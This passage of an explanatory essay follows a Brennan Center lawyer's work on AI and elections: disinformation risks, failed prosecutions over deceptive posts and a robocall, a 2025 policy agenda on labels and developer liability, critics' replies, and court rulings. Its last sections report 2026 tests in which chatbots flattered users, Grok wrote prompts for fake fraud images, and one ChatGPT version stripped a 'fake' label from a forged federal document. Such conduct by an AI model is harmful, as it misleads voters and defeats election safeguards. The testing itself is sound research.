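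She was concerned because even a small effect could matter when multiplied by millions. This is true only if the messages reach millions of people. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but lower cost alone does not give it an audience. She suggested that large volumes of AI-generated content might gain one by manipulating the algorithms that recommend posts on social media.

In her Fronteras Desk interview, she named interactive disinformation as one of her greatest worries. An AI system connected to an automatic dialer could talk with voters and change its approach as they replied. She said this might not happen in the next election. In the April brief, she also speculated about systems that learn over several campaigns how to influence the same voter. She gave no example of anyone using such a system to suppress votes.

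Her earlier article for Just Security, published on 16 February 2024, lists AI last among five reasons to expect worse disinformation than in 2020. She had two coauthors, probably David Evan Harris and Lawrence Norden, who worked together on the Brennan Center guide *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* in May 2024.

The other four reasons are mostly political. Lawsuits and congressional subpoenas had discouraged federal agencies and researchers from dealing with election falsehoods. A former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which tracked election disinformation, said the university's legal fees were approaching $1 million. Social media companies had cut content moderation staff. Election denial groups were better coordinated, and international crises had given Russia, China and Iran more reason to interfere.

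The article opens with the false claim by Rudy Giuliani and his legal team that footage of Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss counting ballots in Atlanta showed fraud. The footage was real, and the case did not involve AI. The two women received racist and violent messages because of what Giuliani said.

Panditharatne and her coauthors wanted AI companies to watermark their output and adopt a common standard for recording where content came from. They were also stricter about open models than she and Giansiracusa had been, calling on companies such as Meta and Stability AI to stop developing and distributing them until the companies could address misuse, including election lies. That condition would have been very difficult to meet, because users can alter a model after downloading it.

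### The Mackey and robocall cases in court

In the April brief, Panditharatne cited Douglass Mackey's conviction as an example of accountability under existing law. Mackey, an influential Twitter user who supported Donald Trump, had posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. One showed a Black woman with an "African Americans for Hillary" sign. He posted the images on 1 and 2 November 2016, though the brief wrongly dates them to the 2020 election. A federal jury convicted him in 2023.

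The Second Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the conviction on 9 July 2025 in *United States v. Mackey*. Prosecutors had charged Mackey under a civil rights law that applies only to conspiracies, so they had to prove that he had agreed with others to interfere with people's right to vote. Their main evidence was a set of messages in private Twitter groups, but they could not show that he had seen them. He no longer belonged to two of the three groups when most of the messages appeared, and he testified that he had found the images on 4chan, a public message board.

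The court ordered an acquittal without deciding whether the law covers lies about how to vote. The ruling removes Panditharatne's example of accountability but supports her case for more specific laws. Both sides agreed that Mackey's posts would not have been a crime under this law if he had acted alone. The same would be true of a developer who built a deceptive chatbot alone.

The prosecution of Kramer over the New Hampshire robocall also failed when a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but said he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. According to Ramer, his defense argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary. It also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message did not name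 Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there.

The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act. On 21 November 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters in a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters (2025). All three had realized the caller was not Biden and had voted anyway.

The judge found that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, federal telephone law and two state laws, and permanently barred him from running similar campaigns, according to the League of Women Voters. The judge ruled by default because Kramer had not appeared in court, so no one challenged the evidence at trial. Kramer has refused to pay the fine or the damages, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

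## The 2025 agenda on AI and democracy, written with Lawrence Norden and others

On 13 February 2025 the Brennan Center published *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, a set of recommendations for Congress, federal agencies and the states. It collects most of what Panditharatne had proposed since 2023 and also covers subjects such as data privacy and the security of companies that supply election equipment. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI about three weeks earlier, and Panditharatne and her coauthors expected the states to carry out much of the agenda.

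Panditharatne, by then senior counsel, is the first of five authors. The second, Lawrence Norden, is vice president of the Elections and Government Program and specializes in election security and technology. He supervises the center's work on election infrastructure, disinformation and AI. He was also lead author of *The Machinery of Democracy*, a 2006 book about protecting electronic elections. Joanna Zdanys, the program's deputy director, works on money in politics, election administration and AI. Daniel I. Weiner, its director, leads the work on money in politics, voting and government ethics. Yasmin Abusaif, counsel, came from the law firm Dechert and covers election administration, security and disinformation.

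Panditharatne probably did a large share of the work, since the names are not in alphabetical order and hers comes first, ahead of three coauthors who held more senior posts. The agenda does not credit chapters to individual authors, and its introduction presents the recommendations as the Brennan Center's vision. Her views are easiest to recognize in the chapter on voter suppression, which closely follows her April 2024 brief, including the changed knowledge requirement for chatbot developers. The chapter on political advertising borrows heavily from campaign finance law, which is Weiner's and Zdanys's field, so her byline shows little beyond her willingness to endorse that chapter.

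### The verdict on 2024

Panditharatne and her coauthors answered "Yes and no" to the question of whether people had overhyped AI's dangers and promise in the 2024 election. Foreign governments had filled copycat news sites with what appeared to be AI-generated stories. Campaigns had run misleading deepfake ads, activists had used EagleAI to challenge voters, and some election officials had tried using AI to draft social media posts. But the worst-case scenarios had not happened, and the coauthors thought it would be a stretch to say that AI had transformed the election.

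They expected this to change as the technology spread. Forecasters did not expect most American companies to adopt AI widely until the second half of the decade, and the agenda assumes that politics will follow a similar path. This is the weakest step in its argument. Wider use gives people more chances to do harm, but 2024 offers little evidence of how much harm would follow.

The recommendations fall into eight areas:

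- **Government capacity.** States and cities would set up advisory councils on AI, train their staff and hire specialists.
- **Transparency requirements.** AI developers would disclose the sources of their training data and which election questions their tools refuse to answer. Social media companies would report how many political deepfakes they find.
- **Data safeguards and corporate accountability.** People harmed by an AI tool could sue its developer more easily, and users would have to opt in before a company collected their personal data.
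- **Civic participation protections.** Agencies could disregard public comments that bots submit under false names. In 2017 bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than a million comments on net neutrality, and investigators caught on partly because the wording was so repetitive. A language model could vary it.
- **Political communications regulations.** Campaigns would label manipulated media and chatbots.
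- **Voter suppression prohibitions.** These cover deceptive AI tools, deepfakes and robocalls.
- **Election security defenses.** Election offices would get money for cybersecurity staff, newer equipment and voter education. A national campaign to teach voters about AI would cost $126 million by the agenda's estimate.
- **Election administration standards.** Federal agencies would issue guidance, require audits and keep a database of AI failures in election offices.

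### Labels on manipulated media

The agenda would require a label on images, video or audio that would leave a reasonable viewer or listener with a significantly different understanding of what was said or done. A campaign could use AI to brighten the sky behind its candidate without adding a label, but it would need one if it cut the word "not" out of an opponent's speech, even if it used ordinary editing software rather than AI. Panditharatne and her coauthors chose a high threshold because voters would stop noticing labels that appeared on nearly everything.

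The duty would fall on candidates, parties, political action committees, other groups that buy ads aimed at voters, and people they pay. Ordinary people talking about politics would mostly be exempt. Large platforms would record in their public ad files whether an ad was synthetic, and might have to detect and label some other deceptive material themselves. The label would be short, such as "This image has been manipulated."

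Panditharatne and her co-authors preferred labels to bans mainly because of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court often strikes down limits on political advertising but has accepted rules requiring advertisers to disclose who paid, since these do not stop anyone from speaking. The co-authors acknowledged that viewers may miss labels, that others can remove them, and that regulators will struggle to check ads shown only to a narrow group of voters. They therefore supported bans on a small class of material, including lies about how to vote and, possibly, fake footage of election fraud.

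The agenda would also require labels on campaign chatbots, a proposal that remains relevant. Shortly after the November 2026 midterms, Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that such chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign does not endorse. The agenda had named almost the same risks 21 months earlier. Labels would show voters that they were talking to a machine, but not whether the campaign endorsed its promises.

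### A ban on deepfakes that deter voters

The agenda repeats Panditharatne's April 2024 proposal to make it illegal, in the 60 days before an election, to knowingly spread fakes such as fabricated footage of a fire at a polling place in order to keep people from voting. A law like Virginia's, which covers false information about when and where to vote and about registration, might not apply to such footage if it gives no false date or address.

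It also proposes that voters, groups that assist them, and federal and state authorities could sue to enforce these rules. Attorneys general would have to correct the false information if election officials could not adequately do so.

The intent requirement protects people who share a fake because they believe it, who may well account for most of its spread. A correction does not require finding the culprit or proving a motive. In the last days of a campaign, a duty to correct fakes could therefore be more useful than the ban.

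### Liability for AI developers

A voter who misses an election because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline would have trouble suing the chatbot's developer. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and it is unclear whether developers owe one to the huge number of people who see their systems' output. Some courts also might not recognize a lost vote as an injury that negligence law covers.

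The agenda proposes a duty to take care to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to voters and elections. Such harm could come from AI tools that wrongly disenfranchise voters or from political deepfakes that deceive the public and carry no watermark. Affected people and attorneys general could seek court orders and civil penalties.

A duty of care would go much further than the change to deceptive practices laws, which would reach only developers who meant to suppress votes. It could make a company liable for an honest mistake that it should have foreseen and prevented. Chatbots are known to make mistakes about elections, so liability would depend largely on what precautions courts considered reasonable. Companies might respond by blocking election questions, which would spare voters some errors but could also leave an information gap like the one the 2022 report described.

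A second obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over content "provided by another information content provider", such as a user's post. Panditharatne and her coauthors argued that a chatbot's answer does not fit that description, because the model composes new text and the developer has shaped the model through training and human feedback. Some courts have denied this protection to companies that materially contributed to unlawful content.

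Those who think Section 230 immunity covers generative AI can argue that the user writes the prompt and that the model learned from other people's text. Courts had not settled the question, and the agenda asked Congress to consider doing so. It cited S. 1993, a Senate bill that would have removed the immunity for claims involving generative AI.

Because liability works best against a company that controls its product, the agenda relies more on monitoring for models that anyone can download and alter. It proposes adapting parts of the European Union's Digital Services Act to require large platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose to elections and give approved researchers access to data. This is milder than the halt on open models that Panditharatne and her coauthors had called for in Just Security a year earlier.

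### AI and the voter rolls

Some election offices already use AI to find duplicate registrations and check signatures on mail ballots. In a Brennan Center survey from early 2024, more than one in ten local election officials said vendors had approached them with products advertised as using AI.

The agenda keeps Panditharatne's earlier proposals for accuracy standards and human review when AI helps remove voters from the rolls, and adds periodic independent audits of the systems. Auditors would send their results to a federal agency, which could publish lists of suitable and unsuitable products. Vendors could not certify themselves, because some have misled officials about how reliable their products are and few election offices have the expertise to check.

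The agenda would require a bipartisan team to agree before rejecting a mail-ballot signature flagged by software, and would give the voter a chance to fix the problem. Studies cited in the agenda found higher rejection rates among young first-time mail voters, elderly voters, voters with disabilities and nonwhite voters.

An official with thousands of flagged names to review and little time may simply approve what the software suggests. Panditharatne and her coauthors warn of this kind of deference. The audits matter because they would measure the errors that reviewers let through.

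### The case that AI's effect is overestimated

Felix Simon, a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Sacha Altay, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich, argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that experts and journalists had exaggerated AI's influence on elections and probably would again. They wrote the paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

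Much of Simon and Altay's argument is that voters are hard to persuade. Voters come to an election with party loyalties and opinions that rarely change, and most pay little attention to politics. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If professionals with billions of dollars can barely change votes, cheaper propaganda should not do much better.

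They also collected counts of AI-generated content from the 2024 elections. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained it. Researchers in Britain confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. In the United States, AI featured in about 6 percent of the examples that the News Literacy Project gathered, and old images used out of context were far more common.

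These numbers make a large effect on the 2024 elections very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about small or local effects, because they mostly cover public or viral material and would not include a robocall or a private conversation with a chatbot. Simon and Altay acknowledge that the evidence is limited in places and does not rule out subtler influence. They do not oppose all regulation, but they worry that alarm will lead to sweeping laws that chill legitimate speech, and will draw attention away from purges of voter rolls, restrictive ID laws and the intimidation of voters and officials.

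The best reply to Simon and Altay's criticism is that many of the agenda's proposals have nothing to do with persuasion. A voter loses her vote without changing her mind about anything if faulty software removes her from the rolls or she turns up on the wrong day. The agenda's conclusion also ranks fixing the underlying weaknesses of American democracy above any AI rule, which is close to Simon and Altay's position. Their criticism is stronger against the agenda's warnings about personalized manipulation, because the agenda offers little evidence that such manipulation works.

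The Munich Security Conference attributed AI's negligible impact in 2024 partly to legislation and companies' own restrictions, and expected the risks to grow. The quiet year therefore does not prove that rules are unnecessary. Linzer and Harper (2025) wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the outcome "should not be mistaken for stability."

In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The operatives did not have to build an audience for their propaganda because the outlets already had readers. It is unknown whether the stories changed any reader's mind.

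### R Street's case against regulating campaign content

A different objection is that such rules do not work. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Elections*, a June 2024 paper by Chris McIsaac for the free-market think tank R Street, predates the agenda but addresses the same kinds of law. Seventeen states already had such laws, and 15 of those states required disclosure.

McIsaac expected that campaigns would follow labeling rules but people who want to disrupt an election would ignore them. Cautious campaigns might also label everything, which would make the labels useless. He doubted that courts would uphold bans on speech based on the technology used to make it. His main precedent was the robocall. Congress restricted calls with artificial or recorded voices in 1991, yet Americans had recently been receiving more than 50 billion illegal robocalls a year. He would rather spend money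 on cybersecurity and on teaching voters to recognize falsehoods.

The agenda's threshold for labeling excludes trivial edits, which is a good answer to the concern about excessive labeling. Its rules for campaign media cover any method of manipulation, so they don't single out AI. To deal with people who ignore the law, the agenda would put duties on developers and platforms, which are easier to find and have money to lose. Those duties still don't address an anonymous or foreign propagandist with a downloaded model, and R Street's argument is stronger on that point.

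The two sides agree on more than this suggests. McIsaac wanted people involved whenever AI helps decide a voter's eligibility or whether a ballot counts, and the agenda also calls for voter education. The robocall figures show that a ban is not enough, but we can't tell from them how many illegal calls there would have been without one.

### Courts and lawmakers

The main legal test came in California, where in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a state law on deceptive election deepfakes. The creator of a fake ad in which Kamala Harris disparaged her own record brought the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*. Panditharatne and her coauthors called the law too broad and suggested that an exemption for satire might have been appropriate.

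In August 2025 the same court struck the law down under the First Amendment, a ruling that fits the agenda's warning about broad restrictions. It also ruled that Section 230 overrode a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. That ruling is a problem for the agenda's proposals on platforms, because the agenda relied on states to act if Congress did not, and states cannot change a federal statute.

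Laws requiring companies to disclose information may fare better in court. The Ninth Circuit had temporarily blocked parts of another California law, on transparency, but the agenda cited the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in the *NetChoice* cases as an encouraging sign. In that decision, a majority indicated that it would be fairly lenient towards laws requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions.

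The California AI Transparency Act, which the agenda recommended as a model, passed in 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires AI companies to embed a hidden marker in the images their tools generate. The agenda called for future laws to also require users to keep the marker in place. The Federal Election Commission declined to propose a rule banning deepfakes in campaign communications, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*.

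The agenda also gave a large role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had trained election offices across the country before the 2024 vote. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Norden said that the administration had since removed much of this support and that many election officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust it. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) reported in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that officials still needed more money, expertise and coordination to deal with AI.

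### The August 2026 chatbot tests

In August 2026 the Brennan Center published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a study of popular chatbots and image generators. Norden co-wrote it, and Abdiaziz Ahmed, a colleague who had contributed to the agenda, has described running the tests. There is no record of Panditharatne working on the study.

The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and fake ballots, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, often while praising the user's patriotism or sympathizing with their suspicions. Norden told Hendrix he had expected the chatbots to give in, since they tend to flatter their users.

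This counts against part of the 2023 essay, in which Panditharatne and Giansiracusa expected language models to be good at producing election falsehoods because their training data was full of them. The rebuttals in the same data and the companies' further training may have helped. Norden cautioned that the chatbots might do worse with a new rumor, though he expected most new rumors to reuse old themes.

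The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Many broken links led to Justice Department and CISA pages that the administration had taken down. The study did not test questions about where and how to vote, on which an error can make someone lose their vote. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were also getting voting facts wrong, at a time when about half of American adults used them.

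The image tests had worse results. The researchers asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused, but xAI's Grok wrote the prompts, and every image tool then produced at least some deceptive material. In one case, a version of ChatGPT declined to forge a federal document and offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fake. A faster version of ChatGPT removed the marking and changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security.

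Most chatbots also failed to recognize AI-generated images, including some they had made themselves. In October, Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that California's new law had not solved this because most chatbots were not checking for the markers. The law does not require one company's marker to be readable by another company's tools, and Norden wanted a common standard or a detector that works across companies.

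In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) reported in September that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the image tests on six generators in October, less than two weeks before the midterms, and found that only one company had made real improvements.
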